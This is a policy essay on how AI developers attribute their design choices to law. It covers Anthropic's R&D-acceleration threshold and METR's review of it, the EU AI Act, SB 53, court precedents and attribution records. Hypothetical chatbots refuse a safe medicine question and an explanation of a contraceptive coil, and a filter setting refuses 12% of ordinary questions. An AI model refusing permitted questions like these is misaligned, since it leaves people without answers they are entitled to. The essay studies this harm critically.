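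Whether progress counts as having doubled depends heavily on the baseline. The policy compares current progress both with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Suppose that, on an invented scale, models would have gained 10 points a year without AI's help, gained 15 a year in the fastest earlier period, and now gain 25. Progress is then 2.5 times the expected pace but only about 1.7 times the fastest earlier pace, so it would count as a doubling if the policy used only the first comparison, but not if it used only the second.

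Anthropic had been close to the threshold for months. Its August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. At that rate, a year brings as much progress as 23.6 months at the baseline pace, compared with 24 months for an exact doubling.

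*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July, so the public wording, "less than a factor of 2", was defensible. But it left out how close to the threshold the estimate was and how uncertain. In a May review, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a survey it relied on.

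When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on an expectation. Anthropic's filing gives a good reason for doing so. Much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators", so by the time tests show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened.

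Others thought there was already enough evidence. Four days before the announcement, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in its assessment or see the unredacted report.

Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because they lack the forecasts and much of the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible safety concern for a company whose chief executive had called for slower progress, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over competitors. METR did have considerable access. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown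 calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

Anthropic itself chose to have this threshold, set it at a doubling, counted expectations toward it and decided what would follow from crossing it. Its policy calls for closer monitoring of critical development work, more security research and systematic checks on whether its models behave as intended. The policy also lists more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

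Earlier versions of the policy had gone further. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones.

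California's SB 53 applied to Anthropic throughout this period but required none of these decisions. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law, and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but Anthropic may not violate that requirement if it breaks a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy. A developer can in effect choose which of its promises the state can enforce.

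The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk extends beyond the compliance framework, so it could apply to the August report. But a prosecutor would struggle to show that "less than a factor of 2" was false when the disputed figure was 1.97. Securities law was probably more relevant to the November announcement. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to disclose material risks to investors, which may explain why the news appeared in an amended prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. Anthropic didn't claim that any law required it to set the threshold or make this determination, so it didn't misattribute its choices to the law.

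### How much does the EU AI Act settle?

The EU AI Act specifies more than the American state laws. It bans some uses of AI and lists others as high-risk, including many in hiring, education and credit. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. But the Act often requires only an "appropriate" level of qualities such as accuracy, and leaves the details to technical standards.

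Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025), call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with binding law on the outside and softer technical standards within. A joint committee of two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the main standards. The Act presumes that a developer who follows an officially recognised standard complies with the duties that standard covers. According to research cited by Burnat and Davidson, AI vendors influence the bodies writing these standards. If so, a developer could help write a standard and later say the law imposed it.

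For most high-risk uses, the developer also checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor. Burnat and Davidson note that the developer often controls the evidence as well, including the training data, the test methods and the records of attempts to make the system misbehave.

A developer can also decide that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk. Article 6 allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human decision. Software that flags marks that are unusual compared with a teacher's past marking could be exempt if teachers properly review each flag before changing a mark, but not if they routinely accept the flags. The developer makes this judgement before selling the software, when it may not know how schools will use it.

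The exemption doesn't cover listed systems that profile individuals, which are always high-risk. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires a developer that claims the exemption to write down its reasons, register the system and show the assessment to regulators on request. Regulators can overrule the developer, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, doesn't require employers to record why they think it doesn't cover them.

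These duties were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the standards weren't ready. Under the proposal, the duties for uses such as hiring and education would begin by December 2027.

Separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show compliance. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, goes further than SB 53. Every company that signs it must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also normally use independent outside evaluators. Each company still defines its own risk levels and decides how much risk is acceptable, but it must justify those decisions to the Commission's AI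 Office.

### What does the US government require of "unbiased" AI?

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets conditions for large language models that federal agencies buy. The White House budget office issued guidance on the order in December 2025. Models must be "truth-seeking", which includes answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

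The order includes no test of neutrality or passing score. It directs officials to "avoid over-prescription" and to let vendors show openness about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), specifications and test results. Vendors generally don't have to reveal model weights. They still decide which data to train on, how to reward answers in training and what a neutral answer looks like.

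If a user asks whether the minimum wage should rise, for instance, a model could summarise the evidence on both sides, list economists' views or decline to give an opinion. A vendor could present any of these as neutral. If it had the model decline and told users that federal rules required this, it would be wrongly attributing its own choice to the rules. The claim would be even weaker for a consumer chatbot, because those rules apply only to what the government buys. A vendor might have a sound commercial reason to maintain one version for everyone, but that would also be its own decision.

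The ban on "intentionally" encoded judgements also leaves out unintended behaviour. Some American models apparently picked up a bias towards Beijing from Chinese state media, and the ban wouldn't clearly cover it. The truth-seeking rule might, if the bias led to factual errors.

Vague conditions can also lead vendors to over-comply. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor may have to pay for removing the model. A cautious vendor might therefore make its model avoid political subjects altogether. To find out why a model avoids them, an investigator could compare the government and consumer versions, read the contract and check whether the model started avoiding these subjects before or after the order.

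California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. A developer that relied on this exception would need to show which contract term conflicted with which of the law's duties. The developer shares responsibility for the conflict because it agreed to the contract.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

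Before these laws existed, governments relied on voluntary commitments. In 2023, leading AI companies began making eight promises to the White House, including promises to test models before release and protect model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. For securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

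A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reason not to publish details of their security, though they could disclose that an outside expert had checked it. Burnat and Davidson read the study as evidence of "widespread partial compliance", with companies using marketing as a form of reporting. Vague promises also make scoring harder, because almost any spending could fulfill a promise to "invest in" security.

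SB 53 turns some promises like these into legal duties. A company must now publish a framework and can face a fine for ignoring it. But the company can still write a vague framework, and the state would have trouble proving a violation of it.

### Do companies use safety techniques to resist regulation?

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use technologies they describe as protective to limit what regulators can demand of them. It borrows the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between using technology to avoid existing law and using it to influence future law.

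Yew and Judge give encryption as one example of avoidance. If a messaging company can't read its users' messages, it doesn't have to search them for the police or decide which ones to remove. They also cite Google's response to a draft of the EU AI Act. Google argued that companies should prioritize privacy-enhancing techniques, and that doing so would make it hard to show compliance with the draft's rules on datasets or to give regulators direct access to data.

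Google's argument resembles the one British companies made about orphan subsidiaries. A developer that chooses a technique that hides its data is partly the cause when it can't show the data to a regulator. But the technique may also protect users, and data protection law may require some form of protection. An investigator could ask whether another technique would have given similar privacy while allowing inspection, and whether the developer considered it.

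Developers can influence future law by what they say about safety tests. Yew and Judge quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in 2024 that the immaturity of AI testing was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had similarly urged the US government to focus on developing "nascent" ways of testing for risk. Yew and Judge argue that such appeals steer regulators towards voluntary standards, which companies largely control.

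Their examples show that companies made these arguments and stood to benefit from them, but not that the companies were insincere. Yew and Judge say explicitly that the technologies may work as advertised. Anthropic's later support for SB 53 counts against the idea that it opposes all regulation, but that law leaves most technical decisions to developers, so supporting it doesn't settle whether Anthropic's arguments were sincere. Supporting a law with thresholds that Anthropic would find costly to meet would be stronger evidence.

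### The case for flexible rules

The argument for leaving specific tests out of AI laws can be correct even though it suits developers. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, in 2024, he wrote that AI regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", a passage included in an earlier analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If a legislature wrote a specific test into law, every new model might pass it within a year, or the test might turn out to measure the wrong danger. Developers would then spend time on a useless test and could cite their scores as proof of safety.

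Even the few fixed numbers in these laws may become outdated quickly. A developer that found a more efficient training method could build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations and fall outside the law. To address this, SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

Regulators also know less than developers. Even after METR's staff had months of access to Anthropic's data, both they and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about how to interpret it. A legislator in 2025 would have had little basis for choosing a doubling over some other threshold, or the right baseline, so it made sense to let the developer propose the measure.

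That argument is stronger for letting developers design tests than for letting them judge the results. METR could check Anthropic's estimate against Anthropic's own definition, and it found a problem with the wording that readers of the public report couldn't have seen. Anthropic invited METR to do this, since neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law requires independent audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to satisfy the bill's opponents.

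## How do courts separate a legal requirement from a company's own choice?

An AI developer sued over what its product did may argue that the law required it. Telephone companies, helicopter makers, vitamin exporters and carmakers have made the same argument in court. As in the drug label cases, courts usually ask whether the company could have acted differently without breaking the law, but they disagree about how much freedom a company must have before the choice counts as its own.

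### Could the company have charged a different price?

In 1989 the British bookmaker Ladbroke complained to the European Commission about France's main racing companies and the PMU, which ran their off-course betting. French law gave the PMU a monopoly on such betting. A lower EU court held that the Commission had to examine whether the French law was compatible with EU law before it could reject the complaint. The Commission and France both appealed. Cosmas, an adviser to the Court of Justice, set out this history in *Commission of the European Communities and French Republic v Ladbroke Racing Ltd* (1997).

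The Court of Justice set the lower court's ruling aside in November 1997. It held that competition law applies only to what companies do on their own initiative. A company is not liable if national law requires the anti-competitive conduct or makes competition impossible. If the law still allows "autonomous conduct", the company is responsible for what it chooses to do. The validity of the national law is a separate question.

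A later case tested how much freedom regulation must leave a company before the company is responsible for its own conduct. Deutsche Telekom owned the telephone lines into German homes, and its competitors had to rent them at wholesale prices set by the regulator. From 1998, Deutsche Telekom charged competitors more for the lines than it charged its own customers for access. For example, if a competitor paid €12 a month for a line that Deutsche Telekom's customers got for €11, the competitor would have to charge more than Deutsche Telekom or lose money. The European Commission fined Deutsche Telekom €12.6 million for this pricing in 2003.

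Deutsche Telekom pointed out that the regulator had set its wholesale prices and also controlled its retail prices. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2008) explains that until the end of 2001 the retail controls worked as a price cap. The company had to reduce the total price of a basket of services by a fixed percentage, but could adjust individual prices with the regulator's approval. For example, if line rental and calls each made up half of a basket whose price had to fall by 4%, the company could raise line rental by 2% and cut call prices by 10%. Deutsche Telekom could have used this freedom to narrow the gap between its wholesale and retail prices, but it lowered its price for ISDN lines, an early type of digital connection.

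In *Deutsche Telekom AG v Commission* (2010), the Court of Justice upheld the fine against Deutsche Telekom because the company had enough freedom to adjust its retail prices. The Court accepted that the German regulator might also have broken EU law, but that didn't reduce the company's freedom. Deutsche Telekom could fairly complain that a regulator had approved its prices, but the approval showed only that the regulator allowed those prices, not that it would have refused higher ones.

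### Who decided how the escape hatch would open?

In 1983 a US Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but couldn't get out and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, claiming the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000. Sikorsky argued that it had built what the military ordered.

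In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court recognised a government contractor defence. The manufacturer of military equipment isn't liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The manufacturer warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

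The first two conditions ensure that a government officer considered the feature in question. Without the third, a manufacturer would have a reason to hide a danger, because revealing it might lose the contract and keeping quiet would let the manufacturer escape liability.

The Court gave two examples of when the defence would generally fail. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can add a safety feature that state law requires and still fulfil the contract. If the government orders a standard helicopter by model number, nobody can say that the government had a significant interest in which way the hatch opened. The Court didn't decide whether Sikorsky had met the conditions, and sent the case back for the appeals court to clarify whether a reasonable jury could have found for Boyle's father.

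Boyle's father had proposed a stricter rule that would have protected a contractor only if it had played little part in the design, or if it had warned the government of the risks and of safer alternatives and the government had told it to continue anyway. The Court declined to adopt this rule because the defence exists to protect the government's decision, whoever drew up the design. A contractor can therefore propose a dangerous hatch and still use the defence if officials really considered the design and knew of any dangers that the contractor did.

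The Court refused to extend the defence in April 2026. *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) arose from a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. The military required its contractor Fluor to hire Afghans, and it had approved the bomber for employment despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. Base rules required Fluor to escort him outside his work site, but on the day of the attack he went undetected for nearly an hour. The Court held, by six votes to three, that federal law didn't block an injured soldier's claims. It explained that *Boyle* applies when the government has directed a contractor "to do the very thing that is the subject of the claim", and the military hadn't told Fluor to leave the bomber unsupervised.

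The dissenting judges thought a court couldn't examine Fluor's supervision without also judging the military's decision to admit a former Taliban member. Their concern is reasonable when applied to the trial, since Fluor has a strong incentive to blame that decision. The majority answered that the claims concerned Fluor's failure to follow instructions, and the Army's investigation had found Fluor primarily responsible.

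### What if a government supports the company's explanation?

American buyers of vitamin C sued four Chinese manufacturers in 2005 for fixing prices. The manufacturers generally accepted that they had, but said that Chinese law required it. China's Ministry of Commerce supported them, in the Chinese government's first official appearance in an American court. The trial judge disagreed that the law required it, and in 2013 a jury found against the two defendants that hadn't settled. The court ordered them to pay about $148 million.

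An appeals court threw out that award in 2016, reasoning that it had to accept the Ministry's explanation if it was reasonable. The U.S. Supreme Court (2018) rejected that approach, holding that judges should carefully consider a foreign government's account of its own law but needn't accept it. The weight the account deserves depends on factors such as its clarity, support and purpose, the authority of the official who gave it, and its consistency with the government's past statements. In 2002, for example, China had told the World Trade Organization that it "gave up export administration" of vitamin C. The Court didn't rule on whether Chinese law had required the price-fixing (Howe, 2018, *Opinion analysis*).

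The appeals court then reached the same result through different reasoning. In *Animal Sci. Prods. v. Hebei Welcome Pharma. Co. Ltd* (2021), two of the three judges read the Chinese rules themselves and concluded that the rules required manufacturers to coordinate their export prices. They thought China might have exaggerated its reforms to the World Trade Organization, and acknowledged that the Ministry might also be exaggerating in court to protect Chinese companies.

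Judge Wesley, dissenting, distinguished between the minimum price and the price the companies charged. The minimum was $3.35 a kilogram, and the Chinese trade body that administered it had written, "We put the limit on the floor prices but not the ceiling prices." An executive at one manufacturer testified that nobody outside the company had ordered it to charge more. If the companies had agreed on $5, the law could have required at most $3.35 of that, and the other $1.65 would have been their choice. The buyers' expert had calculated damages on the assumption that China would enforce the minimum, so a court could have separated the two amounts. Wesley also thought the companies could have left the committee that coordinated prices, but the majority believed they had to coordinate whether or not they were members.

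The majority found it enough that the companies couldn't obey both countries' laws, since American law prohibits competitors from agreeing even on a minimum price. This conflict is a good reason to excuse an agreement on the minimum, but a weaker reason to excuse one on a higher price. The majority also considered the effect on relations with China, which would rarely matter in a dispute about domestic law. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in October 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*.

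If a Chinese AI developer told an American court that Chinese law required its chatbot to refuse certain questions, the court could weigh a supporting letter from China's internet regulator in the same way. Evidence that other lawful Chinese chatbots answered those questions would count against the letter.

### Was the software protecting the engine?

EU law prohibits "defeat devices", which make a car's emission controls less effective in normal driving. It makes an exception for devices needed to protect the engine against damage or accident and to keep the vehicle safe. Carmakers cited this exception for software that reduced exhaust gas recirculation, which sends some exhaust back through the engine to cut nitrogen oxide emissions. They had a real engineering concern, because recirculated exhaust can leave deposits that clog parts of the engine.

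In December 2020 the Court of Justice ruled on software that recognised the official approval test and reduced emissions more during the test than on the road. The Court held that preventing clogging and wear didn't justify this, because the exception for protecting engines covers only immediate risks of damage that create a specific hazard while someone is driving. The carmaker's explanation was also logically weak, since an engine doesn't need less protection in a laboratory than on a road.

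Volkswagen later replaced such software with an update, which the German approval authority accepted. With the update, recirculation worked fully only at outside temperatures between 15°C and 33°C, although much of Europe is colder than that for much of the year. In three Austrian cases in July 2022, the Court of Justice narrowed the exception further. A carmaker must show that, when the car was approved, no other technical solution could have avoided the danger. Even then, the exception can't cover software that reduces emission controls for most of the year in normal driving conditions. In one of the cases, the Court added that a car with a valid approval could still fall short of what its buyer was entitled to expect.

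A carmaker can't rely on the limits of its own design if a better one was available. Carmakers could reply that the exception's wording didn't require the danger to be immediate or rule out a device that operated for most of the year, so they couldn't have known exactly how the Court would limit it. This argument is fairer for the temperature limits than for software that recognised when a car was being tested.

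### When does the law excuse a defective AI product?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. People can claim compensation if a defect caused injury, property damage or loss of personal data, and they don't have to prove that the developer was careless. EU countries must write these rules into their own laws.

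A developer has a defence if it proves that the product's defect is due to compliance with legal requirements. Suppose a law prohibits AI apps from recommending more than 20 units of insulin at a time. A patient who needs 30 units follows an app's advice and falls ill. The developer could use the defence for the limit, because every lawful app would have it. But if the app presented 20 units as the correct dose without mentioning the limit, that omission would be the developer's choice.

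Now suppose the law requires only an "appropriate" limit. The developer chooses 20 units, and an independent assessor certifies that the app meets the law. The defence should fail, because the developer could have set a higher limit and still complied. A certificate of conformity records an assessor's finding that the product met certain requirements, but it doesn't show that those requirements caused the defect.

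The certificate could still help the developer argue that the app wasn't defective, since a court must take safety requirements into account. Under the Directive, the court presumes that the app was defective if the patient shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. But there is no presumption that an app was safe because it met every requirement.

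Technical standards are harder to classify. The EU AI Act's presumption of compliance encourages developers to follow them, but they can comply in other ways. A defect that came from following a standard would therefore probably not be due to a legal requirement. A developer might argue that the standard was the only practical way to comply, and courts have yet to decide whether that would be enough.

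Under the Directive, a court can also examine the developer's explanation by ordering the developer to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case. If the developer refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. In the insulin case, useful evidence would include earlier versions of the dose limit and the developer's reasons for rejecting them.

### What does following a risk framework protect?

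Some American states protect companies that follow a recognised risk framework, even when the framework did not require the conduct that caused the harm. A 2018 Ohio law, for example, gives businesses a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised cybersecurity framework.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, includes a similar protection. Among other things, the Act prohibits developing AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A developer can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review while substantially complying with a recognised framework, such as the one for generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It can also avoid liability if it discovers the violation through testing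 or outside feedback. The protection applies to enforcement by the state's attorney general under the Act, not to an injured person's ordinary lawsuit.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as passed, required more. Developers and users of high-risk AI had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. To use the Act's defence, a company had to discover and fix the violation and also comply with NIST's framework or an equivalent. In 2025 legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the Act from February to June 2026.

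Unlike the Directive's defence, these protections don't depend on whether the law required the developer's choice. NIST's framework describes how to identify, measure and manage risks but, like California's SB 53, lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Following the framework is therefore some evidence of care, but it can't show that the law required a particular dose limit in an insulin app.

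Without such a protection, a company may prefer not to look for problems, because looking creates evidence against it. But courts may accept a well-documented programme without asking whether it worked, as American judges often did with employers' grievance procedures. Colorado reduced this risk by requiring the company to fix the problem, so it couldn't rely on its documents alone.

### Would these tests work for a chatbot's refusal?

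In a hypothetical case, a man asks a chatbot whether he can safely take two common medicines together. The chatbot refuses to answer, he takes both, and he becomes ill. The developer says the law required the refusal. That law, also hypothetical, requires chatbots to refuse at least 95% of requests for help with poisoning someone.

A court could begin by asking whether the developer had a lawful alternative. Its filter has two settings:

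| Setting | Poisoning requests refused | Ordinary medicine questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95% | 4% |
| Higher | 99% | 12% |

Both settings comply with the law, and the developer chose the higher one. The law and the filter's limits can together explain refusals of 4% of ordinary questions. The other 8 percentage points come from the developer's choice of setting. An expert could test the man's question at the lower setting to see whether the chatbot would have answered it. If the chatbot still refused, a court that followed the diesel rulings would ask whether the developer could have used a better filter.

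The court could also ask who specified the design, but the cases treat government approval differently. Suppose a regulator examined both settings and approved the higher one. Under *Boyle*'s reasoning, that could count as the government's decision, even if the developer had proposed it. Under *Deutsche Telekom*, the approval wouldn't be enough, because the developer could still have chosen the lower setting. *Deutsche Telekom* seems a better guide for a chatbot sold to the public, because *Boyle* protects the government's decisions about its own military equipment. If the regulator had approved only a promise to use "appropriate filters", the developer would have difficulty defending its choice under either case.

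It also matters whether the developer disclosed what it knew. If it told the regulator about the 99% but not the 12%, the approval would be weak evidence that the regulator had accepted so many needless refusals. But *Boyle* requires a company to disclose only the dangers it knows about. A developer that never measured how often its chatbot refused ordinary questions would have nothing to disclose, and might be in a stronger legal position than if it had checked.

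These questions are less useful if the filter let the man's question through and the model itself refused. The law permitted an answer, so it doesn't excuse the refusal, but the developer may not have intended it. Product liability partly avoids this problem, because a developer can be liable for a defect it didn't choose. The developer may have a separate defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time wasn't enough to discover the defect.

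If a vague law required only "reasonable steps" against poisoning, the developer couldn't be sure that the lower setting was lawful. If a judge approved that setting years later, the developer's caution might look like a free choice. A fairer test would consider the regulator's guidance and the court rulings available when the developer chose the setting.

Many refusals will never reach a court. The Directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so lawyers could argue over whether defective software or missing information harmed the man. He at least has an injury to claim for, but a woman whose chatbot won't explain how a contraceptive coil works may just look elsewhere, and the Directive offers no compensation for being refused an answer.

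## How could AI regulation and audit show who made each choice?

By the time a court asks whether the law required a developer to block an answer, the decision may be years old and the evidence scattered across emails. Regulators could make developers record their choices at the time, state in writing what the rules do and don't require, and give auditors enough access to test both accounts. Each has drawbacks, and companies could game all of them.

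### Recording each choice

An attribution record would be a short entry for each restriction that a company links to a law. The company would state the legal provision, what it requires, the lawful alternatives considered, the option chosen, who chose it and why. No regulator appears to require a record in exactly this format, which combines several proposals and an official EU form.

The developer in the invented age-check case could fill one in as follows. The section number, dates and reasons are also invented.

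| | Age check | Face scans only | Images kept for 30 days | Sexual health questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provision | Section 4 | Section 4 | None | None |
| What it requires | An effective check before showing sexual content | Any effective method | Nothing (data protection law limits storage) | Nothing |
| Lawful alternatives considered | Remove all sexual content | Credit card or photo-ID checks | Delete each image after the check | A classifier that recognises health questions |
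| Option chosen | Keep the content and check ages | Face scans | The supplier's default setting | A keyword filter |
| Who chose it | Chief executive, 2 March | Head of product, 9 March | Engineering lead, 16 March | Head of safety, 20 March |
| Why | Sexual role-play brings in a fifth of revenue | Lowest price per user | Changing the default would have delayed the launch | The classifier wasn't ready |

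The developer wrote only "due to regulation" in its notice, but a regulator would see from the record that this was true only of the age check. The recorded reasons are also some evidence of intent. For example, an engineer who left a supplier's default in place to meet a deadline probably wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

The record has no entry for the chatbot's refusal to explain how a contraceptive coil works, because nobody chose that refusal. The developer could add an entry after measuring such refusals and deciding whether to release the model anyway. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes something similar for American government agencies that use AI. An agency would keep a dossier on each system and explain why it had deployed any system with a known vulnerability it couldn't fix.

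*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), the closest published proposal for the record itself, sets out ten questions that any record of a disputed decision should answer. The record should let a reader explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes also wants the decision-maker to write the record at the time of the decision, because a reader can't tell a later account from a rationalisation. American courts apply a similar rule to government agencies, which may expand on their original reasons but "may not provide new ones". Under such a rule, a developer that gave "supplier's default" in March as its reason for keeping the images couldn't tell a court two years later that it had kept them for appeals.

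Software can check only part of such a record. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records, and each version had a single defect. A standard format check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the route for challenging the decision were all blank. Brandes wrote stricter checks too, but a false record passes them all. Someone therefore has to compare the entries with evidence from outside the record. In the age-check case, the supplier's contract would show whether 30 days was the default.

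Companies could easily turn the record into symbolic compliance by listing only absurd alternatives or having lawyers write the same vague reason in every entry. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems about record-keeping in general. Twenty-three said employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described people making "mass changes to information" to meet their targets, then reversing them after the audit. But 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and described their own workplaces, so the survey shows that evasion and positive changes both happen, but it is weak evidence of how often. Regulators could make later tampering harder by having companies deposit a dated copy, but this wouldn't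 help if the original entry was false.

Cost is a more serious problem for small developers. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of a system's total cost, and reach €400,000 for some types of system. An attribution record would take much less work. If a developer blamed the law for 40 restrictions and spent four hours documenting each, it would need 160 hours, or about a month of one person's time. Regulators could reduce the work further by requiring entries only for restrictions that a company publicly attributes to a law. Some companies would then stop giving reasons, so the regulator would also need the power to demand an entry after a complaint.

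A company would need to record only its own position on what the provision requires, which it would have to state anyway if it raised a compliance defence. It could still keep its legal advice confidential, as companies normally can, although companies will also object that the record would expose that advice. A developer that blocked health questions because its lawyers were nervous could write "legal caution" without quoting them. If it later relied on their advice as a defence in an American court, it would generally have to disclose that advice.

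### What can regulators put in writing?

A company's record shows only how the company interprets the law. Regulators can make that interpretation easier to check by stating what a rule does not require, as Ofcom did for records of individual age checks. A regulator could publish a list of such statements and add to it whenever a company makes a doubtful claim about what the law requires. This is probably the easiest measure to adopt, since it needs no new law and no access to a company's files.

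The EU's Digital Markets Act has a more formal tool, the specification decision. Article 6(7), the equal-access duty behind the Siri AI dispute, doesn't explain how a gatekeeper must comply, but the European Commission can set out the details for a particular company in a specification decision. According to the Commission, such a decision carries no fine and takes no position on whether the company has complied with the Act. A gatekeeper can also ask for specification itself, so one that complains of unclear duties should be able to show whether it asked.

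The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes how this worked for Google's Android. The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026, consulted on draft measures and adopted its final decision on 16 July. The decision covers 11 features that AI assistants rely on, including starting by voice and carrying out tasks in other apps. Google must open these features to rivals by 1 August 2027, but it has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

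The decision distinguishes what Google must do, what it may do and what it can decide for itself. Google must let users start a rival assistant by holding down the home button. For five sensitive features, it may limit access to assistants that meet objective privacy and security standards. Google and independent certifiers will assess those assistants, and Google can't add commercial conditions. Google decides the technical implementation. If Google turned away a rival in 2027 and said EU law required it to, the rival could check the decision and find that the law permitted such standards but didn't require them. Outsiders could have learned from a similar decision on Siri AI whether the Commission objected to Apple's intermediary or only to its timetable.

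Two earlier decisions, from March 2025, apply to Apple. One covers nine iPhone features that connected devices such as watches and headphones use. The other covers how Apple handles developers' requests for access to its systems. The European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings* sets out the procedure. When Apple rejects a request, it must give clear reasons and name the criteria the developer didn't meet. The developer can appeal to a review board inside Apple and then go to an independent conciliator, at Apple's expense if the developer is a small or medium-sized company. Apple must also justify each rejection to the Commission and publish annual figures.

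Under this procedure, Apple gives its reason to a developer who, unlike most users, knows the technology and has a motive to challenge that reason. The public learns less because conciliation is confidential and developers can keep their requests private.

Gatekeepers must also report on their own compliance at least once a year. The European Commission's *Template Form for Reporting Pursuant to Article 11 of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2023) covers much of what an attribution record would contain. For each duty, the company must describe its measures and say whether they predate its designation as a gatekeeper. It must list the alternatives it assessed and explain why it rejected them. If it restricts access for security or privacy, it must explain why the restriction is strictly necessary and why nothing less restrictive would work. It must also name the people who drafted the report and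 explain any decision not to follow an outside consultant's recommendations.

A company can still answer these questions with little detail. Wolters Kluwer's *Gatekeepers Submit their DMA Compliance Reports* notes that Google's parent company, Alphabet, used to devote three sentences to its duty to allow other app stores. Alphabet said that Android had complied before the Act existed, because users could already install apps and app stores from elsewhere. If so, Google had little to add, and it was at least not blaming the law for its design. But three sentences can't show whether Google could have made installing those apps easier.

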